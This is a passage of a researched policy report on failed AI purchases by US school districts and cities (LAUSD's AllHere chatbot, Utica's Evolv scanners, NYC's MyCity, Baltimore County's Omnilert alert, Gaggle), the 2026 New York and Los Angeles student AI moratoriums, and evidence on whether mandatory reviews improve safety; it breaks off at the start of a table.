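Five of the best-documented failures are a chatbot in Los Angeles schools; weapons scanners in Utica, New York; a New York City chatbot that gave unlawful advice; a false gun alert in Baltimore County; and student-monitoring software in Kansas and Arizona. In each case a school district or city officially acquired the product, rather than a teacher using it through a private account.

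Reporters wrote about these purchases because something went wrong. A city that tests a chatbot and declines to buy it rarely makes the news, so these cases can't show how often reviews succeed. They also can't show that formal purchases are more dangerous than free accounts, which leave far less for reporters to find.

### Los Angeles Unified and AllHere

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the country, launched Ed, a chatbot meant to answer students' and parents' questions about things such as grades and upcoming tests. About three months later the district switched it off because AllHere, the company that built it, had run out of money.

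By every account, the district held a formal competition. It published its solicitation in February 2023, according to Education Week (2024). *Future of LAUSD's AI student chatbot in doubt 3 months after launch* (Chapman, 2024) reports that the school board approved a "competitively bid" contract worth $6.2 million that June. The contract had a two-year term starting in July 2023, with three optional one-year renewals. In LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD's AI chatbot, fails*, a spokesperson defended the process as "rigorous and competitive" and said that no ready-made product did what the district wanted.

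Outsiders can't judge how good the competition was for the Los Angeles school district's chatbot contract with AllHere. In September 2024 The 74, an education news site, requested all the bids and the district's evaluation of AllHere. Seventeen months later a paralegal replied to ask whether it still wanted them. As of March 2026, the number of bidders and their scores were still not public (Keierleber and Moore, 2026, *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*).

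The same article describes a calendar invitation for an "AllHere Meeting" at district headquarters on 18 January 2023, shortly before the solicitation. Debra Kerr, a consultant for AllHere and a friend of the superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, had invited the company's founder and several district officials. The officials named in the article worked in communications, partnerships and fundraising, not IT or purchasing. Keierleber and Moore could not confirm that the meeting took place, and Carvalho has said he had no role in choosing AllHere.

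If the meeting did take place, it may have been within the rules. LAUSD's *Cone of Silence* forbids vendors to contact officials about a contract only between the announcement of a solicitation and the publication of the district's recommended winner. A vendor that talks to officials a month before the announcement can influence what the district asks for, which may matter more than anything it says during the competition.

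LAUSD's board probably saw very little about AllHere's product. *Regular Meeting Order of Business* (2023), the board's agenda for 6 June 2023, doesn't include AllHere but shows the usual format for contracts. Members had 19 large contracts or groups of contracts to approve in one report, including tyres, furniture and school buses. A $13.9 million cybersecurity contract got two short paragraphs and a score of 4 out of 12 for its effect on equity. The standard entry has no place for test results, the vendor's finances or the student data a product would use.

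AllHere's record deserved discussion. Its main product sent text messages to families. Chapman found that it had received $49,390 from a district in Texas and a similar amount from one in Florida, and Miami-Dade's schools had awarded it a $1.89 million messaging contract in October 2022. Los Angeles wanted something much harder to build, for more than three times the price of the Miami deal. The district explained that AllHere was "most aligned" with its vision and was "an established educational technology company", according to the advocacy group PESP (2026), but sharing the district's vision was weak evidence that AllHere could build the product.

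### What the former employee said about student data

In EdSurge's *An Education Chatbot Company Collapsed. Where Did the Student Data Go?* (2024), the district said it had "closely reviewed the platform" throughout Ed's development to make sure it complied with privacy law and district policies. AllHere's contract also required the company to follow the district's security rules.

Chris Whiteley, AllHere's former senior director of software engineering, said the company broke those rules. He told Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, that the software put students' personal details into every request it sent to the language model, even when irrelevant. The chatbot supplied a student's grades and progress towards graduation when given only the word "Hello". The district's reviewers might have noticed the problem if they had tried the same test. Whiteley also said that the software shared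 data with outside companies unnecessarily, and that servers abroad handled seven out of eight requests.

AllHere had laid Whiteley off in April 2024, and no public body has confirmed or rejected his claims. But he gave Keierleber source code that described processing on foreign servers. The district replied that AllHere could not store student data outside the United States without its written consent. That doesn't answer the complaint, which was mostly about where companies processed the data and who kept logs of it. A contract that restricts only storage may not restrict either.

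Whiteley said that he warned district officials, the district's inspector general and the state education department before AllHere collapsed, and that none of them replied. The state department told Keierleber that it has no authority over which AI programs a district uses. *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* (Keierleber, 2024) reports that the inspector general's staff interviewed Whiteley after his claims became public. The inspector general's reports to the board for 2024 and 2025 don't mention AllHere.

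### What Los Angeles lost, and what followed

The district tested Ed with about 1,000 students before launching it to 55,000 more. On 14 June 2024 AllHere announced that it had furloughed most of its staff, and the district shut Ed down. The district had paid about $3 million and said the payments were appropriate for work performed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carvalho will appoint task force after collapse of company* (2024). That claim is hard to check without the invoices. The newspaper had trouble finding anyone who had used any part of the system since the launch. Carvalho promised a task force that would report in about three months, but its findings had not appeared as of June 2026, according to Seshadri (2026).

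Two criminal investigations followed, and more is publicly known about one than the other. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). Prosecutors allege that she greatly exaggerated AllHere's revenue and falsely listed New York City's school system as a customer. She pleaded not guilty, and by March 2026 the case had shown no activity for months. The alleged victims are investors, and it isn't known whether Los Angeles received the same list of customers. If it did, it could have checked the claim by calling New York's school system.

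On 25 February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home, the district's headquarters and a Florida property that the Miami Herald linked to Kerr. Kerr says AllHere never paid her a $630,000 commission on the Los Angeles deal, which would be about a tenth of the contract's value (Ding and Watson, 2026, *2 years after $3 million deal with bankrupt chatbot firm*). The board put Carvalho on paid leave two days after the searches, and he resigned on 21 June (Associated Press, 2026, *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search*).

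Carvalho denies wrongdoing. As of 23 June 2026 he had not been charged with a crime, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026). The warrants were sealed as of March, and the authorities have not said what they are investigating, though unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that the searches concerned AllHere. The FBI had also looked into how the district awarded contracts for a plan, announced in 2013, to give every student an iPad. That investigation ended without charges.

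### Weapons scanners in Utica

Evolv Technology sells walk-through scanners that use AI to distinguish weapons from other metal objects. In 2022, the school district in Utica, New York, paid about $3.7 million to put them in its 13 schools. On 31 October that year, a student carried a knife past the scanners at the district's high school and stabbed another student. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later described the knife as seven inches long.

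A laboratory at the University of Southern Mississippi had tested the scanner in 2021, but the public version of its report left out important results. The BBC later reported that the scanner had missed large knives on 10 of 24 walk-throughs (42%). Even with so few trials, the true miss rate was probably at least about one in five. It's unclear whether anyone in Utica saw the full results before the purchase. A reviewer who had asked for them, or carried a kitchen knife through a borrowed scanner, would have had good reason to doubt the sales pitch.

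After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC. Guards who search half the students for no reason will probably start waving people through. Utica replaced the scanners at the high school with ordinary metal detectors.

In November 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. More than 800 schools in 40 states were using the scanners. Evolv settled without paying a penalty. The settlement bars it from making such claims without evidence. It also required Evolv to let certain school customers cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years and did not let them leave early.

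### New York City's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot for business owners in October 2023, alongside its plan for using AI responsibly. The city's technology office ran the project, so nobody had bypassed the IT staff. The chatbot used Microsoft's Azure AI service, drew on more than 2,000 city web pages, and carried a warning that its answers might be wrong.

In March 2024, reporters from The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, and its local partners asked New York City's chatbot ordinary questions. It said landlords could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three practices are illegal in the city.

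Then-mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online, arguing that the city had to use new technology in the real world to fix its flaws. That argument supports a trial with volunteers who know the law, but it is a weak reason to keep a public service running, because a landlord who followed the advice could face a discrimination claim. A warning doesn't help much either, because people who need to ask usually can't tell when the answer is wrong.

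New York City's lawyers would probably have caught the chatbot's errors if they had spent a day or two checking its answers to 100 test questions. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot unusable and said he would shut it down. It had cost nearly $600,000 to build. Nobody knows how many business owners acted on its advice.

### The false gun alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County's school system in Maryland bought software from Omnilert that looks for guns in live security camera footage. Local news outlets reported that the contract cost about $2.6 million. People check each image the software flags before anyone calls the police.

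On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice with a bag of Doritos. The software flagged the bag as a possible gun. The district's safety staff looked at the images, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched the boy, and then found the bag.

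Omnilert acknowledged that there had been no gun but said the process had worked as intended. The superintendent likewise defended the software because it had raised an alert for humans to check. Both were right about the software, which will inevitably mistake some objects for guns. But the district had bought a whole procedure, which sent armed police to a child after trained staff had correctly decided there was no danger.

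A drill could have revealed this, but a test of the software's accuracy would not have. Staff would send a fake alert on a weekday evening, cancel it, and check whether everyone who got the alert also got the cancellation. The district could repeat the drill every term at no cost beyond staff time.

### Gaggle in Kansas and Arizona

Gaggle scans what students write and store in their school accounts and alerts staff to signs of self-harm, violence or other danger. Students and parents in Kansas and Arizona have sued school districts in federal court, saying this monitoring violates their constitutional rights. Stateline mentioned both lawsuits in August 2026 and reported no ruling in either.

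The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, began using Gaggle software in November 2023 under a contract worth roughly $160,000 over three years. Current and former students sued in August 2025. They say the software searched their work without any suspicion of wrongdoing and removed art students' photographs it wrongly treated as nudity. In Arizona, a student in the Marana district sued after his school suspended him over a joke threat he typed on a school laptop.

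The Associated Press found through a public records request that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in Lawrence over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 false alarms over homework. Roughly a third of the alerts therefore concerned real issues, which is better than the 15% in the earlier invented example, and district officials said the software had let them reach students at risk of suicide. It is hard to say whether that justifies scanning every student's files, and the school board should have debated the question with figures like these.

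The plaintiffs object to the search itself, so the tool might be unlawful even if the vendor showed it was perfectly accurate. Only a legal review before the purchase could have addressed that risk.

### Four kinds of failure

A purchase can fail because nobody reviewed the product, the review checked the wrong things, officials overruled a sound review, or nobody checked the product after deployment. The third column in the table lists checks that might have caught the problem. The public record of most of these reviews is thin, so the buyer may have done some of the checks listed.

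| Case | What went wrong | Check that might have caught it | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed, Los Angeles | The vendor collapsed, and allegedly mishandled data | References, accounts, and a look at what the software sent to the model | Checked the wrong things |
| Evolv, Utica | The scanner missed a knife | Full laboratory results, or a walk-through with a knife | Checked the wrong things |
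| MyCity, New York City | Unlawful advice | 100 legal questions, repeated after updates | Checked the wrong things, then too little after launch |
| Omnilert, Baltimore County | Police acted on a cancelled alert | An evening drill | Procedure not tested after deployment |
| Gaggle, Lawrence | Many false alarms, and a constitutional challenge | Legal review, and a regular count of false alarms | Checked the wrong things, and perhaps too little after deployment |

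None of the five cases clearly lacked any review, but San Diego's schools came close. In summer 2023 the district bought a tool that suggests grades for students' writing. A teacher later said it saved her time but sometimes gave the wrong grade. Two school board members then said they hadn't known the district had signed a contract involving AI, according to The Markup's *California's two biggest school districts botched AI deals* (2024). The tool was part of a larger deal with a textbook publisher, which the board had approved on its consent calendar. Staff may well have reviewed the tool, but the elected board made no decision about AI grading.

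These cases also include no clear example of officials overruling a sound review. In Baltimore County, the police came even though safety staff had assessed the alert correctly, but that was a mistake about one alert rather than a decision to ignore a reviewer. Interviews by Johnson and colleagues suggest that overruling is common, since reviewers in several cities could not stop a purchase that failed the city's standards. Such cases probably stay out of the news because the reviewer's objection is in an internal email.

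As far as the public record shows, the buyers' own monitoring didn't uncover any of the five problems. Utica learned from a stabbing that its scanner missed knives. The other problems came to light through a laid-off engineer, reporters, students and the handcuffing of a boy. Monitoring may catch problems more often than these cases suggest, because a problem caught early is unlikely to make the news. But New York could have found what reporters found by asking its chatbot some questions, and Lawrence could have done so by counting its alerts.

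Formal purchasing didn't prevent the most expensive of these failures. Los Angeles held an open competition and a public vote, and still lost its chatbot within a year of signing. A competition helps only if bidders are scored on proof that they can do the job, and in Los Angeles the scores were still not public almost three years after the vote.

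## What happened when New York and Los Angeles schools switched student AI off?

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States each announced a one-year stop to generative AI for students. New York City's stop applies up to eighth grade, when students are about 14, and high school students face tight limits. Los Angeles' stop applies to every grade.

Both districts had blocked ChatGPT before, Los Angeles in December 2022 and New York in January 2023, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023, New York's chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot. Los Angeles was considering looser rules by August, and it launched its AllHere chatbot in spring 2024.

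The first bans targeted a single website. By 2026, students were also encountering AI in reading programmes, maths software and tests that the districts had approved.

### New York's draft and the opposition to it

New York City Public Schools released draft guidance on 24 March 2026 that sorted uses of AI by traffic-light colours. Almost all student use fell under yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers.

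Leonie Haimson, the privacy campaigner, belonged to department working groups on AI. In Gothamist's *NYC schools get AI guidance using red light green light model*, she complained that officials had refused to give the group "the most basic information", including the names of AI products in schools. Officials may not have had a full list. At a city council hearing in June, they struggled to say which AI products schools used, or how many schools used them. Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026) explains that schools make most software purchases themselves and the department doesn't always track them.

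Parents organized quickly. In late April, more than 100 people testified on AI at a nearly seven-hour meeting of the Panel for Educational Policy, New York City's school board, according to Chalkbeat's *The AI rebellion grows in NYC*. The city had withdrawn a plan for an AI-centred high school just before the meeting. *Last night at the PEP, we defeated another AI product* (2026), a blog post by the campaign group NYC Public School Parents, reports that the Panel rejected an AI product for pre-kindergarten to second grade that night.

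New York City's schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, admitted in May that the draft guidance had "missed the mark". In June, 29 of the 51 council members signed a letter saying that parents and teachers hadn't been involved enough in the guidance and that it didn't adequately address student privacy (GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026)).

### The purchasing pause

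On 6 July, Samuels emailed principals and asked them to stop buying educational software until the final guidance came out. He exempted software for "mandated services or school opening needs". The department also sent schools a survey asking which software they used.

The pause affected existing software as well as new AI products, because schools often have to submit a new purchase order every year for programs they already use. Two weeks before classes began, principals couldn't renew online gradebooks, according to Chalkbeat's *New year, no software for NYC schools*. One school leader called it "a huge pain".

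The pause had the sensible aim of keeping schools from buying products that the new policy would then forbid. The department didn't know which products contained AI, so it could hardly have paused only those. But the pause held up gradebooks without affecting free chatbot accounts or AI features added to existing subscriptions.

### What New York stopped and what it kept

The final policy came out eight days before the start of school. It bars software with generative AI that students use directly from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) reports that this affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of the system. The policy also bans companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, in every grade.

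There are exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English. The mayor's education adviser, Ailish Brady, gave the example of eye-tracking software that allows a student with severe cerebral palsy to type. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but New York City Public Schools forbids staff to use it for grading, monitoring behaviour or deciding a student's placement.

High school students may use AI in career courses, such as computer science, and in five pilots. All high school students must also take two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and where it goes wrong. The pilots can include at most 50,000 of the roughly 300,000 students above eighth grade, and at most five classes per school. A student may use Quill, a writing tool, for up to 15 minutes a week and Edia, a maths tool, for up to 20.

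The city chose these five tools partly because they had passed its privacy and security review and keep students doing their own thinking. Its stated reasons don't include evidence that students learn more with them. The pilots are supposed to test whether they do, but in its policy the department promised only a "limited evaluation plan", which it was still developing.

### The 38 products

At the press conference, Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the city would discontinue "more than 38 previously allowed programs", or disable their AI, because they didn't meet new safety and oversight standards. He didn't name them, but Chalkbeat got the list after more than a month of requests and described it in *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026). The list includes widely used reading and maths curricula, assessment tools, and a chatbot the department had developed itself.

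The earlier approval covered only data privacy and security. In September the city began asking whether students interact with generative AI, so an approved product could break the rules without having changed. The 38 products weren't necessarily more dangerous than the rest. In its announcement, the city also promised to review every technology tool for ethics, evidence of learning and vendors' accountability, and to bar any that isn't "mission-critical to learning". But it had not yet built the capacity to judge bias or teaching value, so it seems unlikely that anyone had measured the 38 against those standards. The city reported no trial or error rate for any of them.

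Several companies told Chalkbeat that their products don't use the kind of AI that the policy prohibits. The department replied that its restrictions apply to student-facing generative features, not necessarily to whole products, and that it was working with companies to find out which features they could turn off. The table shows the status of some of the products in late October, according to *紐約市禁逾38款學生用AI工具 部分廠商質疑產品誤上黑榜* (2026), a summary of press reports by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

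| Product | Purpose | Company's response | Position in late October |
|---|---|---|---|
| All In Learning | Student assessment | Turned off AI grading | Cleared for more than 100 schools |
| Magma Math | Maths teaching, with AI-generated hints | Turned off its AI features | Cleared on 5 October |
| Amira | AI reading tutor in more than 200 schools | None reported | Barred completely |
| Department's own chatbot, built with Microsoft | Teaching assistant in six schools | Not applicable | Switched off |
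| Wordly | Translation for English learners | Denies using generative AI | Flagged, despite the company's objection |
| Read180 and Arriba la Lectura, from the publisher HMH | Reading | Denies having student-facing AI | Flagged, despite the company's objection |

Amira's case suggests that the city hadn't checked each product on the list before the announcement. In the press conference transcript (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026), Brady names Amira as a product whose AI the city would turn off, and says a product would leave schools entirely if its AI couldn't be turned off. The department later decided that Amira's main function doesn't work without AI, so more than 200 schools lost the whole tutor.

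Wordly's dispute depends partly on the department's definition of generative AI, which is AI that creates new text, images or other content in response to a user's instructions. A translation tool arguably does that, even if its maker thinks of generative AI as chatbots. But the policy also lets English learners keep necessary tools, so Wordly could qualify for an exception even if it is generative.

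Haimson warned against trusting companies' claims about their own AI and called for an independent, more transparent review. She has a point, since vendors have an interest in getting off the list, but being on the list isn't proof either. A staff member could log in with a test student account and see within minutes whether a chatbot appears. It is harder to tell whether a language model wrote an ordinary-looking hint. For that, the department would need a technical description from the vendor, as Prince George's County requires, and preferably someone able to check it.

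The list is also not an inventory of the AI in New York's schools. When a reporter asked whether the city now had one, Mamdani said it had catalogued the products it was discontinuing and the five it was allowing. The average district has thousands of digital tools, so the 38 on the list are probably a small part of what New York's students can open. Principals still have to judge whether any other program breaks the rule.

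### The Panel and the Oracle contract

The Panel for Educational Policy votes on the department's contracts and needs 13 votes to approve one. In March 2025, it held up $517 million of IT contracts after a losing bidder asked for a delay (Chalkbeat, *NYC education panel holds up $517 million in IT spending*, 2025).

In late August 2026, the Panel voted on a $1.65 million contract extension with the software company Oracle. The contract supports a help centre for more than 150,000 employees and an enrolment centre that takes about 1,000 calls a day. The extension fell four votes short, with nine members in favour, six against and two abstaining. Mamdani had appointed a majority of the members only a month earlier.

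Concerns about AI and data privacy helped defeat the Oracle contract at first, according to Chalkbeat's *AI backlash hits NYC school IT systems*, although officials said that no AI tools were attached to it. Officials warned that rejecting the deal could disrupt "mission critical" systems, and on 30 September the Panel approved it by 16 votes to four, with two abstentions. Zimmerman (2026), in *Oracle deal wins NYC school board approval*, describes members as reluctant and doubts that they can be relied on to support it next time.

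A month's delay probably changed little for students, and Zimmerman reports no new terms in exchange for the second vote. The Panel's refusal had more effect in April, when it turned down a product for young children that the city could do without. Members who refuse to renew a system that answers 1,000 calls a day need a replacement ready, and building one takes much longer than a month. They would have more bargaining power if officials brought them such renewals a year early.

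### Los Angeles

Hours after New York's announcement, officials in Los Angeles told a committee on AI that the district would turn off generative AI on its devices for one year, for all of its estimated 378,000 students. Mills Rodrigo reports that the decision surprised even district officials. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to the meeting to demand a stop and had to rewrite their speeches as they gave them. The district had restricted screen time earlier in the summer but had no specific rules on AI.

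It is unclear how the district enforces the decision. It can presumably block chatbot websites on the laptops it manages and turn off AI in the accounts it issues, as San Francisco did with Google's AI in December. Neither step would remove AI from a maths program that has it built in. Los Angeles would need something like New York's list to do that, and there is no sign that it has published one.

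The Los Angeles policy includes high school students, who in New York can still use AI in pilots and career courses. But the Los Angeles rule covers district devices, so it doesn't appear to apply to a student's own phone, even at school. In New York, a statewide ban already prohibits students from using phones during the school day.

New York relies mostly on trust. Asked about enforcement, Mamdani said he expected principals, superintendents and teachers to follow the rules. Gould (2026), in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year*, reports experts' concern that schools had only a week to check their software for AI and also had to police homework and essays. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, told Education Week (2026) that simply switching generative AI off across whole schools is very difficult and perhaps impossible.

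### Supporters and critics

Supporters see the moratoriums as a way to put the burden of proof on vendors. Mamdani said he had not seen a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. His claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) calls the research mixed, with some studies finding that personalized AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. Mixed evidence is still a reasonable basis for caution with six-year-olds, especially if a school can teach reading well without the product.

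Some parents complained that nobody had asked them. Council member Lincoln Restler received dozens of complaints about one school where children talked to an AI program to learn to read. He said the parents, teachers and principal didn't want it. Kelly Clancy, who founded a parents' group that campaigned for the moratorium, became alarmed when her son told her that AI reading assessments were replacing books in his fourth-grade class (Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*).

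Many campaigners wanted a stricter policy. New York's AI Moratorium Coalition, which had asked for a two-year moratorium, called the policy a "step in the right direction" but objects to the high school pilots, the loose limits on staff, and the lack of measures for judging tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the coalition, argues that teenagers especially need protection because even adults use chatbots as free therapy. Clancy thought the policy wouldn't change conditions in schools much, partly because the screen time limits for older children are only recommendations.

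Critics argue that students will need to know how to use AI, and that a classroom with a teacher is the best place to learn. Schroeder (2026) argues in an Inside Higher Ed column, *Big School Districts Pause AI Access at School*, that students suffer when boards take away effective tools. New York's two lessons a year only partly address this, since students can learn in 90 minutes that a chatbot can be wrong but can't get good at catching its errors. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology companies, backed the policy but recommended that high school students get more than an hour a week with career-related AI tools.

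The most common practical objection is that students will keep using AI at home and on their phones. When a reporter raised this at the press conference, Samuels said only that the city would keep supporting teachers and talking to parents.

How much the objection matters depends on the student's age. A six-year-old who used Amira because a school assigned it is unlikely to look for a reading tutor at home, so removing it from school probably ends that use. A 13-year-old could have ChatGPT write an essay on a phone before the moratorium and still can. For that student, New York has removed only the AI that a teacher could see. The city could reduce cheating more directly by having students write more of their essays in class, which doesn't require controlling their phones.

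Some parents say the new rules have helped them set limits at home, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels*. Those limits could matter more than any website block, but there are no figures on how many families have set them.

### What anyone has measured since September

Three months in, neither district seems to have published data on how much students use AI, how many get around the rules, or whether they are learning more or less. A survey this winter couldn't show whether use in New York has fallen, because the city has no figure for last year to compare it with. Officials admitted before the moratorium that they had little hard data on how much AI schools were using (Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026)).

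A Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, teachers, officials and outside experts is due to report in April 2027. The city will then decide whether to extend, change or end the policy. By April the policy will have been in place for about seven months, and state test results from this school year probably won't be available.

The city could still learn something about whether Amira helped. More than 200 schools lost the tutor at the same time, while others never had it. If both groups give young children the same reading tests, the department could compare how much their scores changed between last year and this one. New York also introduced screen time limits in September, but these apply to both groups, so they wouldn't distort the comparison much. The schools that chose Amira may differ from the rest, for instance because more of their students were behind in reading, so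 the department should match schools with similar earlier scores. If the schools that lost Amira did just as well as the others, the city would have a good reason not to buy it back.

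## Do mandatory reviews make AI use safer?

Mandatory reviews make AI use safer if fewer people are harmed than would have been without them. A test would compare how often a particular harm occurs, such as false accusations by monitoring software or thefts of student data from vendors, in places that require reviews and in similar places that don't. Auditors in New York and Australia have come closest, but they didn't make that comparison. There may be no published study that does, either for schools or for local government.

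Most of the evidence concerns steps that come before any effect on safety, such as whether officials filled in the forms and whether vendors changed their products or lost sales. It is still useful, because a review that never changes a purchase is unlikely to prevent harm. But even many rejections would prevent no harm if the products were harmless or staff kept using them.

### Counting the people who go around the gate

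A fair count of incidents has to include those caused by staff who avoid the review. Suppose 1,000 city employees use unreviewed chatbots, and each has a 1% chance per year of causing a serious incident, so the city can expect 10 incidents a year. The city then requires a review, and the approved tools turn out to be half as risky.

| After the review begins | Few go around it | Many go around it |
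|---|---|---|
| Use approved tools (0.5% risk each) | 600 people, 3 incidents | 400 people, 2 incidents |
| Stop using AI | 200 people, 0 incidents | 200 people, 0 incidents |
| Use private accounts (2% risk each) | 200 people, 4 incidents | 400 people, 8 incidents |
| Total | 7 incidents | 10 incidents |

These figures are invented, as is the assumption that private accounts are riskier because nobody at work can see and correct mistakes. In the right-hand column, the review does not reduce the overall risk, and 200 people lose a tool they found useful. In both cases, a city that looked only at approved tools would report that it had halved the risk.

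Reviews can also do harm by delaying useful tools. If a good AI reading tutor waits a year for approval, a class goes without it that year, and incident reports won't record the loss.

### New South Wales

The education department of New South Wales, in Australia, reviews digital products for more than 2,200 public schools with about 780,900 students. The Audit Office of New South Wales' *Security and privacy of student information* (2026) gives the most detailed account of these reviews in practice. The auditors consulted 37 schools, visited three of them, and focused on 2023 to 2025.

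The department has two levels of approval. It negotiates contracts with the vendors in its two online marketplaces, which offered 79 learning apps and nine school administration systems in April 2026. It also rates a wider range of products for security and data protection in a catalogue called Assessed IT, without signing contracts with most of their vendors. In May 2026 the catalogue listed 1,019 products, of which 461 were "allowed", 232 were "use with caution" and 326 were "do not use".

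The reviewers rejected almost a third of what they rated, but schools had many ways to bypass them. More than 60% of the learning apps that the 37 schools reported using were not in the marketplaces. Of these, 21 were rated "allowed", 25 "use with caution" and four "do not use". Another 13 had no rating.

There is weak evidence here that ratings influence which apps schools use. Of the 50 rated apps in use outside the marketplaces, four (8%) had the worst rating, compared with 32% of the whole catalogue. But the department may have rejected many products that few schools wanted, and a school might not tell an auditor about an app it knows it shouldn't have.

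Many schools also misunderstood the ratings. They assumed the department had a contract with every vendor in the catalogue, so some didn't ask parents for consent. A review can do harm if it makes people less careful with a product than they would have been without it.

Since the third term of 2025, schools have had to choose learning apps from the marketplace once their existing subscriptions run out. The rule came too late for the auditors to assess its enforcement.

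Even the marketplace vendors mostly assess themselves. Their contracts require independent security certificates and regular self-assessments, but the department couldn't demonstrate that it routinely reviewed them. The Audit Office summarizes a 2026 study by Jin and colleagues that helps explain why such reviews matter. They tested 200 learning apps that Australian schools and education departments had recommended, and 84% began sending data to other companies as soon as the app opened. Some apps whose privacy policies denied collecting personal data sent identifiable information within seconds.

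This is better evidence than a certificate because the researchers observed what the apps did. But it doesn't measure the effect of reviews, since an app can be recommended without being reviewed, and the Audit Office's summary includes no comparison with apps that nobody recommended. If 95% of those had sent out data at launch, the 84% for recommended apps would be a modest success.

### Products that reviewers changed or stopped

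A reviewer's power to refuse a product seems to matter a great deal. An IT director in a city that required AI reviews told Johnson and colleagues about turning down a secretive vendor, whereas purchases often went ahead where reviewers could only advise. The director's refusal was the only clear one in 19 interviews, and nobody knows whether the product would have hurt anyone. Some of the cities were still doing their first AI risk assessments at the time, so there were few results to report.

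Safer Technologies 4 Schools (ST4S), the shared Australian assessment, had covered more than 200 products by February 2022. Over a third had needed security or privacy improvements to meet its criteria, according to Technology Decisions' *Safer tech in schools* (2022). These figures come from a manager at the body that runs ST4S, who has an interest in its success. But if the figures are right, about 70 products improved, probably for every school that used them, including schools that never read an assessment.

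The 200 products were also only about 5% of the more than 4,000 that a survey had found in Australian schools. And some of the improvement may come from vendors learning what to write rather than fixing their products. Vendors first complete a questionnaire about their own product, and Education Services Australia's *ST4S Readiness Check* explains that those who fail get recommendations and can try again as often as they like. The full assessment requires evidence, so it should catch some vendors that improved only their answers.

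In New York State, the officials responsible for data protection in schools sometimes use their authority to stop a product that staff are already using. The New York State Education Department's *Chief Privacy Officer's 2024 Annual Report on Data Privacy and Security* describes one official who was investigating an overloaded wifi connection when they discovered, by chance, an assessment tool that had no privacy agreement. The official stopped its use immediately. Another stopped staff from using an unapproved app to schedule meetings about special education.

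New York City withdrew 38 school products in September 2026, a far larger set of refusals, but published no measure of the harm this prevented.

### Surveillance ordinances in practice

Surveillance ordinances leave the decision to elected councils, which often approve plans that their own advisers oppose. In 2023 San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board recommended against a police plan for about 500 streetlights with cameras and licence plate readers, but the council approved it that August. In 2024 Seattle's council approved police cameras and software for a "real-time crime center", although the community group that reviews surveillance proposals had advised against them.

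Neither vote means the ordinance failed. The councils heard the objections in public and decided that the likely help in solving crimes was worth the intrusion. That is much better than approving drones without knowing it, as the Seattle council did, but an informed vote doesn't make a risky system safer.

New York City's 2020 law on police surveillance is weaker because it only requires the police to publish a policy for each technology and invite comments. In 2022 the city's Department of Investigation criticised the police for covering several similar technologies with one policy, which allowed them to adopt new tools without publishing new policies.

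A researcher could test whether these laws protect people by counting the drivers police stopped because a plate reader misread their license plate. The count would have to cover the years before and after an ordinance, and similar cities without one.

### Audits of paperwork

New York City's government has hardly had a mandatory AI review to evaluate. The state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the city's AI governance in 2023 and published a follow-up in August 2026. By April 2026 the city had started a risk assessment process, but on a "consultative or voluntary basis", and it relied on agencies to report their own AI tools (City & State, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026). Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had not finished writing requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. DiNapoli had found much the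 same a year earlier in state government, where agencies were relying on a brief state policy with no means of enforcement and no inventory of AI systems (*State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads*, 2025).

New York City's schools have a central process for vetting vendors, but the comptroller's auditors objected that officials couldn't tell which schools used which products. Vetting a vendor helps less if officials can't find the schools that use it after something goes wrong. After the PowerSchool breach, officials had to contact schools individually to learn that four were affected, according to Chalkbeat. When the auditors asked schools which record systems they used besides the two central ones, 218 of the 528 that replied named at least 70 applications between them.

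Since 2020 Canada's federal government has required departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before they use an automated system in decisions about people. Departments answer the questionnaire themselves and publish the result. A higher score brings stricter safeguards, such as outside peer review. A published form is good evidence that an official thought about the risks, but finding out whether applicants then received fewer wrong decisions would require error rates from before and after.

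The table grades the evidence by what it measures.

| Evidence | Main result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
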